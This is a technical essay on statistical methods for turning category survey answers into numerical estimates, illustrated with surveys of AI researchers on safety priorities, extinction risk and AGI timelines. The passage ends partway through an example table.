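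Professional forecasters' numbers contain errors too. *Quantifying noise in survey expectations* (2023) follows the same forecasters over time because real differences of opinion and random noise both make the numbers vary, and a single round of forecasts can't separate them. Any noise in the numbers will also affect thresholds that come from one round of paired answers, and the spread of those numbers will overstate disagreement.

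### Giving everyone the same case to rate

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of a case that every respondent rates on the same scale they use for their own opinion. Since everyone rates the same case, differences in the ratings should reflect differences in how people use the scale. For the safety question, a vignette might describe a country that raises its spending on AI safety research by 10%, and respondents would say whether this is "about the same", "more" or "much more".

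If respondents' personal thresholds follow a normal distribution, two vignettes are enough to estimate the average threshold and how much thresholds vary between respondents. Suppose 16% of respondents call a 10% increase "more", and 84% call a 40% increase "more". Then 10% is about one standard deviation below the average threshold and 40% is about one above it, so the average is about 25% and the standard deviation about 15 percentage points.

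We can use these invented figures to estimate how much varying thresholds might distort the results for 2022. With d at 25%, the average respondent wanted 58% more effort, with a standard deviation of 68 points. Part of that spread comes from differences in thresholds. If thresholds and opinions are independent, we can subtract the variance of the thresholds, which leaves a standard deviation of √(68² − 15²), or about 66 points, for opinions. The correction is small because opinions vary much more than thresholds. It would be much larger on a question where researchers mostly agree.

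Independence is a strong assumption, because someone who wants society to spend ten times as much on safety research may dismiss a 20% increase as "about the same". Vignettes also work only if everyone understands the described case the same way and judges it by the standard they use for their own answer.

Unlike the other extra questions, vignettes can handle answers that have no units. An AI survey could describe a harm with a stated probability and severity, and ask how concerned the respondent would be. If computer security researchers answered "extreme" and theorists answered "substantial", their answers about real risks would need adjusting before anyone compared them. The vignettes would put the two groups on the same scale, though concern would still have no natural unit.

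### Leaving d unknown

An analyst who can't estimate d can still report results that don't depend on it. The simplest is the mean divided by the standard deviation, μ/σ, in which d cancels out. The share of a normal distribution above zero is Φ(μ/σ). For the 2022 safety question the ratio is 0.85, and Φ(0.85) is 80%. So if the thresholds are symmetric and opinions are normal, about 80% of respondents leaned towards a higher priority, including some who ticked "about the same" because the increase they wanted fell below the threshold. On the preferred pace of progress in 2023, only 52% leaned towards faster.

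Analysts can also measure relative movement if d stays constant. Das and colleagues estimate a series of inflation expectations on an arbitrary scale, then stretch and shift it to match the mean and variance of actual inflation. This doesn't change the timing of its rises and falls or its correlation with actual inflation. A report on AI opinion could skip this step and present the series in units of d.

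For the safety question, the mean rose from 0.96d in 2016 to 2.33d in 2022. If d was the same in both years, this is an increase by a factor of 2.4, whatever the value of d. For the mean to have stayed the same, d would have to have shrunk by nearly 60%, so that researchers in 2022 reported changes less than half as large as those they would have reported in 2016. Calculating this break-even value is useful when d is unknown, because readers can judge whether such a shift is believable.

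### Letting thresholds differ between people

In *Quantifying Heterogeneous Survey Expectations*, Lahiri and Zhao (2013) matched category answers to numerical ones in the Michigan survey for 1979 to 2012. They found evidence that thresholds differ between households, change over time and are not symmetric. In their 2015 version, they also found strong evidence against the assumption that forecasts are right on average.

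Their replacement is the hierarchical ordered probit. An ordinary ordered probit is the latent normal model with explanatory variables, so that the average opinion can depend on age or education, for example. The hierarchical version lets the thresholds and the standard deviation depend on such characteristics as well. In Zhao's version, each respondent has

lower threshold = −exp(Wβ₁)

upper threshold = lower threshold + exp(Wβ₂)

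standard deviation = exp(s + Zβ₃)

W and Z are lists of the respondent's characteristics, the βs are the weights on them, and s is a general level that can change from month to month. The exponential function is always positive, which keeps the upper threshold above the lower one and the standard deviation above zero. For any set of weights, the model gives each person a probability of answering "up", "same" or "down". The fitted weights are the ones that make people's actual answers as probable as possible.

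Zhao fitted this model to 294,055 Michigan answers from March 1982 to December 2020. Men with high incomes and more education had the narrowest "same" band, meaning they reported smaller changes than other people. Researchers at AI conferences have similar levels of education, which may make their thresholds more alike than the general public's. But AI researchers may disagree about what counts as safety research, whereas households agree on what "prices" means.

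In this model, collecting more data does not separate differences in opinion between groups from differences in their thresholds. If theorists tick "more" more often than other AI researchers, they may want a bigger increase, or they may have lower thresholds for every answer. Raising a group's opinions by 10 points has exactly the same effect on its answers as lowering both of its thresholds by 10 points. Das and colleagues therefore assume that the lower of the two thresholds is the same for everyone. Zhao lets both thresholds vary, so when a characteristic such as age affects both opinions and thresholds, only the precise form of the equations separates the two effects. Vignettes would be safer for an AI survey.

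The model also needs many rounds. We can tell a wide "same" band from close agreement only when average opinion moves, because the answers of a like-minded group then shift more abruptly. Zhao had 466 months of data, while ESPAI has four rounds.

The category answers are also compatible with two interpretations of the model's standard deviation. Das and colleagues treat it as disagreement between households. Zhao treats it as each household's own uncertainty, and measures disagreement by how much the households' predicted opinions differ.

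### Checks against numerical answers

In Lahiri and Zhao's comparison with the numerical answers, the hierarchical model estimated average expectations better than the Carlson-Parkin method did, most noticeably during the 2008 recession. They improved the estimates further by assuming that forecasts are right on average within a moving window of time, rather than over the whole period. The resulting series tracked the numerical answers well under quite different economic conditions. But this improvement depends on regular recalibration against an outside series, which doesn't exist for most AI questions.

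Estimating the spread is harder. *Measuring Disagreement in Qualitative Expectations* (Mokinski, Sheng and Yang, 2015) compared many measures of disagreement using two household surveys that collect both category and numerical answers. The best measures let the thresholds change over time and replaced the normal distribution with either a t distribution, which has heavier tails, or a piecewise uniform distribution, which spreads opinions evenly within each of several ranges. Their estimates correlated highly with the spread of the numerical answers.

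Zhao later compared one of these measures with the hierarchical model and five simple measures that use only the shares. One of the five is the standard deviation of the answers when "down", "same" and "up" count as −1, 0 and 1. The table gives the fraction of the month-to-month variation in the spread of Michigan households' numbers that each explained.

| Measure from the category answers | Variation explained |
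|---|---|
| Five simple measures | about 22% to 37% |
| Mokinski and colleagues' measure, with a t distribution | 55% |
| Hierarchical model, disagreement only | about 34% |
| Hierarchical model, uncertainty only | 48% |
| Hierarchical model, both | 54% |

The hierarchical model needed individual answers and personal details, yet it did no better than a measure that uses only the published shares and lets the threshold drift. Even the best measures left almost half of the variation unexplained, although some of that must be noise in the numbers. Mokinski and colleagues' measure also uses actual inflation over the previous twelve months to set its drifting threshold, d. An AI survey could therefore copy the measure's t distribution but not its method for setting d.

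The t distribution makes little difference to the AI results. With the version Zhao used (four degrees of freedom, which gives fairly heavy tails), the 2022 mean for the safety question becomes 2.15d instead of 2.33d. An 8% error in d would have the same effect, and we can't know d that precisely.

Evidence from purchasing managers also suggests that the choice of distribution is secondary. *A Comparative Study of Alternative Methods of Quantifying Qualitative Survey Responses* (Dasgupta and Lahiri, 1992) used American managers' answers about the prices they were paying for materials, so that it would test the conversion and not people's skill at forecasting. It converted the answers using normal, logistic and t distributions, compared the results with an official price index, and found that the approach could explain about 60% of the monthly variation. Asymmetric and changing thresholds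 improved this only marginally.

In India, the hierarchical model wasn't clearly better than the balance statistic. When Das and colleagues combined the two to track actual inflation, the best weights were not significantly different from equal, and the combination was about as accurate as the better of the two alone. At one point the hierarchical model's estimate jumped from 9% to nearly 15% as the share answering "same" became very small, while the balance statistic hardly moved.

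The Indian survey also shows why the choice of reference point matters. Before 2014, nearly 95% of households expected prices to rise, and in some quarters fewer than 10 out of more than 4,000 expected them to fall. When answers are this lopsided, the Carlson-Parkin estimate of the mean can fall even though answers have moved up. A panel that splits 10/10/80 between "less", "same" and "more" has a mean of 4.8d, but if half of those answering "less" switch to "more", the mean drops to 4.4d. Das and colleagues avoided the problem by regrouping the answers by whether households expected inflation to be higher or lower than it was at the time. Designers of AI surveys can build a similar comparison into the question. Almost everyone would agree that AI systems will be more capable next year, so it is more useful to ask whether progress will be faster than it was last year.

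Most of these checks used households, but at least one used specialists. *Measuring disagreement in qualitative survey data* (Mokinski, Sheng and Yang, 2023) estimated disagreement from financial market experts' forecasts of up, same or down, and obtained levels consistent with the numerical forecasts in a separate survey. Financial experts forecast the same few series every month and soon learn the results. AI researchers surveyed about their field's long-term effects get no such feedback, so they have less reason to converge on a common meaning of "more" or "likely".

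### What "likely" means to different people

Even colleagues can set very different thresholds for the same probability phrase. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed in a report to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent of the CIA later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Rating scales in general have this problem. *Quantifying Fuzziness due to the scale of Measurement in Response Systems* notes that the answers on such scales usually lack clear boundaries that everyone understands, and proposes a way to estimate how much of the variation in the answers comes from this vagueness. That amount depends partly on how many answers the form offers. Extra categories therefore have a drawback, because each one adds another boundary for people to interpret.

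In a survey of experts from several fields, a difference in vocabulary can look like a difference in belief. Suppose statisticians and security researchers have the same distribution of views about some risk from AI, with an average probability of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. The statisticians say "likely" for anything above 55%, while the security researchers say it only above 70%. About 63% of the statisticians would then answer "likely", but only 25% of the security researchers would, so a newspaper could wrongly report that the two fields were deeply divided about the risk.

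Nobody seems to have measured how AI researchers from different fields read these words, so we don't know whether the real differences are close to this large. A survey could easily find out by asking a random subset of respondents what probability they take "likely" to mean. Printing the probabilities next to the words would remove most of the problem.

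## Fitting categories that have stated numerical bounds

Printed bounds remove the need to estimate d. If "unlikely" covers 21–40% and "about even chance" covers 41–60%, respondents should move from one answer to the other at about 40%, however they would normally use the words.

Known thresholds also let us test the bell curve on a single question, because we only have to estimate μ and σ. Five bands give four independent shares, and estimating μ and σ uses two of them, which leaves two for testing the fit. Four bands leave one, and three bands leave none.

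### The straight-line check

Suppose a share F of respondents chose answers at or below a bound t, and let z = Φ⁻¹(F). If opinions follow a normal distribution, then

z = (t − μ)/σ

This is the equation of a straight line, so we can check the model by plotting z for each bound against the bound. The line has slope 1/σ and crosses zero at μ. If the points bend, opinions aren't normally distributed on that scale. A curve that starts steep and then flattens means opinions crowd together at low values and have a long tail at high ones.

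ESPAI's question about the intelligence explosion argument suits this check because its five answers have percentage ranges. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round of the survey, gives the shares for 2016. The other columns and all the fits below are new calculations.

| Argument broadly correct? | Share in 2016 | z at upper bound | Normal fit, percentage scale | Normal fit, log-odds scale |
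|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | −0.64 | 26.4% | 26.1% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 0.00 | 22.4% | 24.1% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 0.55 | 22.8% | 20.3% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 1.18 | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | none | 12.1% | 11.8% |

The bounds are 20 points apart, and z rises by 0.64, 0.55 and 0.62 from each bound to the next, so the four points lie close to a straight line. A least-squares line through them gives a mean of 41% and a standard deviation of 33 points. A normal distribution with these values reproduces all five shares to within two percentage points.

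### Deciding whether the line is straight enough

Real answers never lie exactly on the line, because of chance. The chi-square test asks whether the gaps are larger than chance would explain. If O is the number of people who chose a band and E is the number that the fitted curve predicts, then

χ² = the sum over all bands of (O − E)²/E

The analyst compares the χ² statistic with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of bands, minus one, minus the number of quantities estimated from the data. With five bands and both μ and σ estimated, there are two degrees of freedom, and a χ² above 5.99 is significant at the usual 5% level. With four bands, there is one degree of freedom, and the threshold is 3.84.

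Strictly, μ and σ should be the values that minimize χ² or the maximum-likelihood values, and the two pairs are usually very close. A spreadsheet solver can find them, starting from the least-squares line. The χ² test also becomes unreliable when the model predicts fewer than about five people in a band.

For the intelligence explosion question, χ² is about 0.0028 times the number of respondents. The whole 2016 survey had 352 respondents, so χ² is at most about 1, far below the limit. We would need more than 2,000 respondents to distinguish a misfit of this size from chance.

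Passing the test is weak evidence when few people answer. With these shares, the test would reject an even spread of opinions, with 20% in each band, only if there were about 150 respondents or more. With 100 respondents, it could not reliably distinguish a bell curve from an even spread.

### Percentages below zero

The fitted curve puts 11% of the researchers below a probability of 0% and 4% above 100%. The test can't detect this flaw because it counts only how many people fall into each band, and anyone the curve places below 0% is counted in the band below 20%.

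The usual remedy is to measure probability in log-odds, a scale with no upper or lower limit. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2, 1% has −4.6, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. A normal distribution on this scale can extend indefinitely in both directions, and every value still corresponds to a probability between 0% and 100%.

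On the log-odds scale, the bounds 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% become −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39. The points again lie almost on a straight line. The last column of the table shows an even closer fit than before, but this is no reason to prefer the log-odds scale, because chance could easily produce the deviations from either line. Between 20% and 80%, log-odds rise almost in proportion to the percentage, so we can hardly distinguish the two scales using a question with bounds only in that range.

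ESPAI's 2023 question about AI explaining its own choices in 2028 has bounds at 10% and 90%. Grace and colleagues report that 26% answered "very unlikely" (below 10%), 35% "unlikely" (10–40%), 20% "even odds", 15% "likely" (60–90%) and 5% "very likely" (above 90%). The paper misprints the range for "even odds" as 20%, but it must be 40–60% given the ranges on either side. The shares add up to 101%, so the calculation rescales them to total 100%.

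On the percentage scale, z rises by 0.030 per percentage point between 10% and 40%, 0.029 between 40% and 60%, and 0.027 between 60% and 90%, so the line is nearly straight. On the log-odds scale, z rises by 0.51, 0.72 and 0.45 per unit over the same ranges, so the line is clearly steeper in the middle. The best log-odds fit predicts that 15% of respondents would choose "even odds", but 20% did.

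About 650 people answered each of the same survey's questions about AI systems in 2043. If a similar number answered this question, χ² would be about 1.4 on the percentage scale (p = 0.5) and about 15 on the log-odds scale (p = 0.0005). The test would therefore reject the log-odds scale, which keeps every probability between 0 and 100%, and accept the percentage scale, whose fitted curve puts 18% of researchers below zero. That is about two thirds of everyone who answered "very unlikely".

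A likely reason is that the middle band contains more people than any smooth curve on the log-odds scale can fit, perhaps because some respondents choose "even odds" to mean that they don't know. The percentage-scale fit is good enough for reading off a share between 10% and 90%, such as the share of researchers above 50%, but it is useless below 10%.

### The 2024 answers on human extinction

Most of the interesting answers about extinction are below 10% or not far above it. ESPAI respondents give these probabilities as numbers, not categories, but published accounts often report only the share of people above one or two values. An analyst who has only those shares is in the same position as one whose data come in three bands.

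For the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports the combined answers of 1,489 researchers to three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean answer was 18.2%. Of these researchers, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave a chance of at least 25%.

So 49% of the answers were below 10% and 74% were below 25%. The corresponding values of z are −0.025 and 0.643, a difference of 0.668. On the percentage scale the two bounds are 15 points apart, so

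σ = 15/0.668 = 22.4 points

μ = 10 + 0.025 × 22.4 = 10.6%

Zero is then 0.47 standard deviations below the mean, so 32% of the researchers would have to give extinction a negative probability (Φ(−0.47) = 0.32).

On the log-odds scale, 10% becomes −2.197 and 25% becomes −1.099, so

σ = 1.099/0.668 = 1.64

μ = −2.197 + 0.025 × 1.64 = −2.16

Converting −2.16 back to a probability gives a median of 10.4%. The mean is higher because researchers' probabilities can be much further above the median than below it. The mean has no simple formula, but averaging the probability numerically over the normal curve gives 18.3%.

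Some work uses a third scale, the logarithm of the probability itself. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses this scale to plot answers to ESPAI's extinction question from 241 language models and 1,321 researchers surveyed in ESPAI. The log-probability scale spreads out small probabilities well, but it ends at 100%, while a normal curve extends past that point. Neither this scale nor the log-odds scale can represent an answer of exactly 0%.

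| Scale on which opinions are normal | Median | Mean | Impossible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 10.6% | 10.6% | 32% below zero |
| Logarithm of the probability | 10.4% | 26.5% | 5% above 100% |
| Log-odds | 10.4% | 18.3% | none |
| Reported for the pooled answers | not given | 18.2% | none |

All three curves match the two shares exactly, so we can't use the shares to choose between them. The log-odds curve fits the reported mean best. Counting everyone below zero as having answered 0% raises the percentage scale's mean only to 15.2%, which is still too low. Portfolio reports a median of 10% for the most general version of the question, and all three scales come close to it, so we can't use the median to choose either.

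The match between 18.3% and 18.2% is partly luck. If 27% of researchers, rather than 26%, had given at least a 25% chance, the predicted mean would have been 18.8%. Quite different distributions can also have the same mean. For example, if 49% of researchers answered 3%, 25% answered 15% and 26% answered 50%, their answers would reproduce both shares and the mean of 18.2%, but would not form a bell curve on any scale.

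Combining three versions of the question could distort the shape, because a mixture of different normal curves isn't normal, but the effect is probably small. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 47%, 51% and 41% of respondents to the three versions gave at least a 10% chance. If opinions had the same spread on each version, the averages differed by at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

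A bigger danger is using two values that are too close together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the general version in 2023. Since 47% gave at least 10%, only about 3% of respondents seem to lie between 5% and 10%. Fitting a normal curve on the log-odds scale to those two points gives a standard deviation of almost 10 and a predicted mean of about 38%, more than twice the real one. People give round numbers such as 5% and 10% and rarely anything in between, so the small share between the two values reflects rounding, and it makes the fitted curve too wide. Rounding affects bounds of 10% and 25% less because they are further apart.

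*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, using almost the same question as ESPAI but with percentage bands to choose from. The median answer before the event was the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The paper lists the bands as one possible reason its results differ from ESPAI's, along with a self-selected audience, changes in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

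A quick way to estimate a mean from bands is to treat every answer as the midpoint of its band. This works well if opinions fill the bands fairly evenly. On the intelligence explosion question, it gives 43.0%, compared with 42.8% from the log-odds fit. It would work badly for a question about extinction, because if the lowest band were 0–20%, every researcher in it would count as 10%, twice the median answer ESPAI recorded in 2023.

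A single published value is not enough to fit a model. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French press account of an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, reports that more than four in ten AI researchers put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. That share could come from a narrow spread of opinion just below 10% or from a wide spread around 5%.

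### Dates in the Cybernews poll

The same poll asked its 103 respondents when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Cybernews defined this as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press account, 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Another 3.9% thought it impossible.

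The natural bounds are 0, 2 and 5 years from the date of the poll. The shares up to each bound are 22.3%, 46.6% and 66.0%, and everyone else, including those who answered "never", goes into an open band above five years.

| Bound | Share up to bound | z | Rise in z per year since the last bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.3% | −0.76 | none |
| 2 years | 46.6% | −0.09 | 0.34 |
| 5 years | 66.0% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

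The line becomes half as steep after two years. The first two bounds imply that the standard deviation of opinion is 3 years, but the last two imply 6. The best-fitting single normal curve has χ² = 6.2 with one degree of freedom (p = 0.013), so the test rejects it.

This result depends on where we put the bounds. The answers "within two years" and "three to five years" leave a gap, and someone who expects AGI in two and a half years could choose either. If we put the bounds in the middle of such gaps, at 2.5 and 5.5 years, the line still bends, but χ² falls to 2.9 and p rises to 0.09, so the test no longer rejects the curve. A survey can avoid this ambiguity by using date ranges that meet, such as "before October 2028" and "October 2028 to October 2031".

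The bend is unsurprising, because people who think in terms of "soon" and "far off" may feel that the step from 20 years to 30 is smaller than the step from 2 years to 12. A logarithmic scale has this property because it places equal ratios at equal distances. But the logarithm of zero doesn't exist, and more than a fifth of these researchers think that AGI is already here. Analysts therefore use log(years + c), where c is a positive number of years.

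A small c stretches the near future a lot, while a very large c leaves the scale almost the same as ordinary years. For the AGI answers, c = 1.54 makes the three points lie exactly on a line.

The exact fit is no evidence for the normal curve, because the analyst has adjusted three quantities, μ, σ and c, to match three points. As with the three-way answers, no degrees of freedom are left. Some value of c will straighten any three points that bend this way, as long as the bend isn't too sharp. An analyst who tries several values and then runs the test as if c had been known in advance will accept the normal curve too easily. To avoid this, the analyst can either count c as an estimated quantity, which leaves one degree of freedom with five bands, or choose c before looking at the answers.

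The choice of scale affects estimates outside the range of the data. The best normal curve fitted to years has a median of 3.0 years, with 90% of opinions below about 8 years. The best normal curve fitted to log(years + 1.54) has a median of 2.4 years, with 90% of opinions below about 17.5 years. Both curves describe the same 103 answers, and only a question with bounds beyond five years could help us choose between them.

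The scale ends at −c, so c = 1.54, taken literally, implies that nobody thinks AGI arrived before the spring of 2025, about a year and a half before the poll. But some of the people who answered "exists already" may well think it arrived with earlier chatbots.

The poll's question on recursive self-improvement has a much later bound. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better version of itself that can repeat the process with little human involvement. Playtech reports that 26.2% think this capability already exists, 21.4% expect it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years. Plotted against ordinary years, the line is nearly seven times as steep before the two-year bound as after it. Setting c = 0.76, half the value for AGI, makes it straight. The same people answered both questions, so c can't be a general fact about how they perceive time and is just the value that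 fits each question's answers.

### How much the fitted curve matters for ESPAI's timelines

ESPAI's date questions allow a similar check, because half the respondents give a number of years rather than a band. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalyses the 2023 data, gives the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of their answers about HLMI. These percentiles are equally spaced on a normal curve, so on the right scale the 15th and 85th should be equally far from the 50th.

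| Years until HLMI has a … chance | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | c that makes the steps equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | −1.25 |
| 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 67 |

No single scale makes all three rows normal. The plain logarithm of years (c = 0) works fairly well for the middle row, where the steps are factors of 2.9 and 2.5, but it leaves a long tail of late dates in the top row and a long tail of early dates in the bottom row. Part of this irregularity comes from round numbers, since changing one answer from 20 years to 15 would move c a lot.

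Adamczewski was mainly interested in a different curve, which describes a single respondent's uncertainty. The gamma distribution used for this in ESPAI's standard analysis has only two parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's three year-probability pairs exactly, but usually not all three. Each respondent's answers therefore leave one number for checking the fit, as do the answers to a question with four bands.

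For many people the contradiction is large. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve made it 99.98% likely, which changes the odds by a factor of 777. Adamczewski attributes such cases to the standard analysis's use of the squared difference between the two probabilities as its measure of error. A difference of 0.05 then counts the same near 50% as near 99%, where it represents a much greater change of opinion. He estimates that this produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. He therefore tried a different measure of error, other standard curves such as the Weibull distribution, and flexible curves that pass through all three pairs.

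Adamczewski rates the choice of curve as having a minimal effect on the combined forecast once the individual curves are averaged. Two other choices mattered far more. These were whether to combine the individual curves by their mean or their median, and whether to use the question about all tasks (HLMI) or the one about all occupations, which Grace and colleagues call full automation of labour.

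| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The form of the question affects the result more than the choice of curve does. Grace and colleagues found that people asked for years at fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed years put it 34 years away.

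The normal assumption can cause errors with category answers. In Adamczewski's analysis, each of many respondents gets a separate curve, so a curve that is too high for one person can offset a curve that is too low for another. The latent normal model fits one curve to everybody, so nothing offsets its errors. It would fail, for example, on the probability that all occupations will be automatable by 2080 or by 2100, because his plots show a big cluster of respondents near zero and another near 100%, while a normal curve has only one peak.

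### Severity levels that span orders of magnitude

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. For each risk, each expert gave probabilities for five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The levels had printed numerical bounds, so a separate curve can be fitted to each expert's answers.

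The levels cover wide ranges. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm extends up to 1 million deaths or $10 billion, and "catastrophic" harm means more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion. The straight-line check is only useful on a logarithmic scale, because on an ordinary scale that runs to 1 million deaths, the bounds 1 and 100 would be almost indistinguishable.

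The logarithms depend on whether we measure harm in deaths or dollars. From the lower to the upper bound of "substantial", both grow by a factor of 100. Across "severe", deaths grow by a factor of 10,000, but dollars by only 100, or 1,000 if we use the $100 billion at which "catastrophic" begins. A line that is straight for deaths therefore can't also be straight for dollars. The implied exchange rate also falls, from about $1 million per death at the lower bounds to between $10,000 and $100,000 at the upper bound of "severe". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of a level may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that experts may have had different kinds in mind.

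The published percentages are averages of the experts' individual probabilities, so a normal curve fitted to them would mix each expert's uncertainty with disagreement between experts, as ESPAI's averaged HLMI curve does. The chi-square test doesn't apply to these averages because it needs a count of people in each band. A better analysis would fit a curve to each expert's five probabilities and then compare the experts' means. Saeri and colleagues have published the data, so anyone can try this.

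Averaging levels scored from 1 to 5 hides the most important part of the distribution, the chance of catastrophic harm. AI systems with dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers both have an average severity of 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and the second 16.6%, assuming no new measures against either. The 95% intervals overlap (16.9% to 26.4% and 12.0% to 21.6%), so this difference is uncertain.

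A fitted curve on a logarithmic scale has the opposite weakness, because the highest level has no upper bound. For example, an invented risk might have a 50% chance of killing more than 1,000 people and a 20% chance of killing more than 1 million. The second bound is three factors of ten above the first, and Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, so the standard deviation is 3/0.84, or about 3.6 factors of ten. The curve's average is about 4 × 10¹⁷ deaths, tens of millions of times the population of the world. The curve matches both probabilities, but nearly all of its average comes from death tolls larger than the world's population.

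The same curve gives sensible estimates near the stated bounds. If "catastrophic" had started at 10 million deaths instead of 1 million, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 20% to 13%. Saeri and colleagues report that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if present practices continue, and they warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across that 10% threshold.

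## Testing normality with pairs of questions: the polychoric test

Most ESPAI questions have no numerical bounds on their answer categories, so the straight-line check doesn't work for them, and a single such question can't test the normal model. But if the same people answer two questions, we can count each combination of answers, and there are more combinations than thresholds to adjust.

The polychoric test uses these counts to check a normal model even when all the thresholds are unknown. However, it checks how two opinions vary together, while the Carlson-Parkin method depends on the shape of each opinion's own distribution.

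### From two questions to one table

For example, ESPAI has one question about the value of working on Russell's problem today and another about the problem's difficulty. If we merge the answers on each side of the middle one, each question has three answers, and every respondent falls into one of nine cells, such as "more valuable, harder".

The model gives each respondent two latent opinions, X for value and Y for difficulty, and assumes they are jointly normal. This is stronger than assuming that each is normal on its own, and it means that a single number, the correlation r, describes the whole relationship between them. Because the units are arbitrary, we can give both opinions a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then if we know someone's X, our best guess for their Y is rX, and the spread of Y around that guess is the same for every X.

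If the thresholds are s₁, s₂ and so on for X, and t₁, t₂ and so on for Y, the expected share in row i and column j is

πᵢⱼ = the probability that sᵢ₋₁ < X < sᵢ and tⱼ₋₁ < Y < tⱼ

This is the volume under a two-dimensional bell curve above one rectangle, and software calculates it numerically. If nᵢⱼ people gave that combination of answers, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

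ln L = the sum over all cells of nᵢⱼ ln πᵢⱼ

One-step estimation finds the thresholds and r together by maximizing ln L. Two-step estimation first gets the thresholds from each question's own shares, using Φ⁻¹ as before, and then maximizes ln L over r alone. Olsson compared the two in 1979 and found very similar results. Maydeu-Olivares reports in *Testing categorized bivariate normality with two-stage polychoric correlation estimates* that the two-step version then became standard because it needs less computation.

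The estimate of r is the polychoric correlation, or the tetrachoric correlation if both questions have only two answers. It is usually stronger than the ordinary correlation between answers scored from 1 to 5, because sorting opinions into a few categories loses detail about how they are related. In *smartcor*, Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2026) simulated normally distributed opinions with a true correlation of 0.6 and five answer categories. The ordinary correlation was about 0.05 too low, while the polychoric correlation had almost no bias.

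### Splitting both questions at the median

The simplest table has two rows and two columns. Suppose we split researchers into a higher and a lower half on each question, and let p be the share who are in the higher half on both questions. Then p is 1/4 if the two opinions are unrelated and 1/2 if they are identical.

To find p for other correlations, we can build the two opinions from independent standard normal variables U and V:

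X = U

Y = rU + √(1 − r²)V

If we plot U against V, the cloud of people is round, so the share of people in any wedge from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 360°. The people with X above zero fill one half of the plane, and those with Y above zero fill another half, turned from the first by the angle whose cosine is r. The two halves overlap in a wedge of 180° minus that angle. With r = 0.5, the angle is 60°, so the wedge is 120° and p is 120/360, or 1/3.

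Solving for r gives, in radians,

r = sin(2π(p − 1/4))

If a third of researchers are in the higher half on both questions, the model therefore implies a correlation of 0.5. But any share p from 0 to 1/2 gives some correlation r, so the model always fits the table perfectly. This is also true when the splits aren't at the medians, because the model has three parameters (two thresholds and one correlation) to match the table's three independent shares.

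Yule objected in 1912 that some yes-or-no facts have no scale behind them, since "all those who have died of smallpox are equally dead". Pearson and Heron replied that such views would do "irreparable damage" to statistics. Muthen and Hofacker (1988), in *Testing the Assumptions Underlying Tetrachoric Correlations*, recount the dispute and argue that data can help to settle it if people answer at least three yes-or-no questions. Three questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the shares of people giving each combination must add up to one, so seven of the shares are independent. The model uses six parameters, three thresholds and three correlations, which leaves one degree of freedom for testing it.

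### Degrees of freedom

More answer categories also make a test possible. A table with R rows and C columns has RC − 1 independent shares. The model uses R − 1 thresholds for the rows, C − 1 for the columns and one correlation. The degrees of freedom are therefore

(RC − 1) − (R − 1) − (C − 1) − 1 = RC − R − C

| Table | Independent shares | Quantities estimated | Degrees of freedom | Limit at the 5% level |
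|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | no test |
| 3 × 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7.81 |
| 5 × 3 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 14.07 |
| 5 × 5 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 25.00 |

Two statistics measure the misfit. Pearson's X² is the same chi-square statistic as for the numerical bands, summed over cells. The other is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which also compares the observed number of people in each cell, O, with the expected number, E:

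G² = 2 × the sum over all cells of O ln(O/E)

G² measures how much more probable the observed table is under a model that can match every cell exactly than under the latent normal model. G² and Pearson's X² are usually close when every cell has enough people.

In an invented panel of 300 researchers, 100 chose each answer to each question. The table shows the observed counts, with the expected counts in brackets.

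| | Easier | As hard | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
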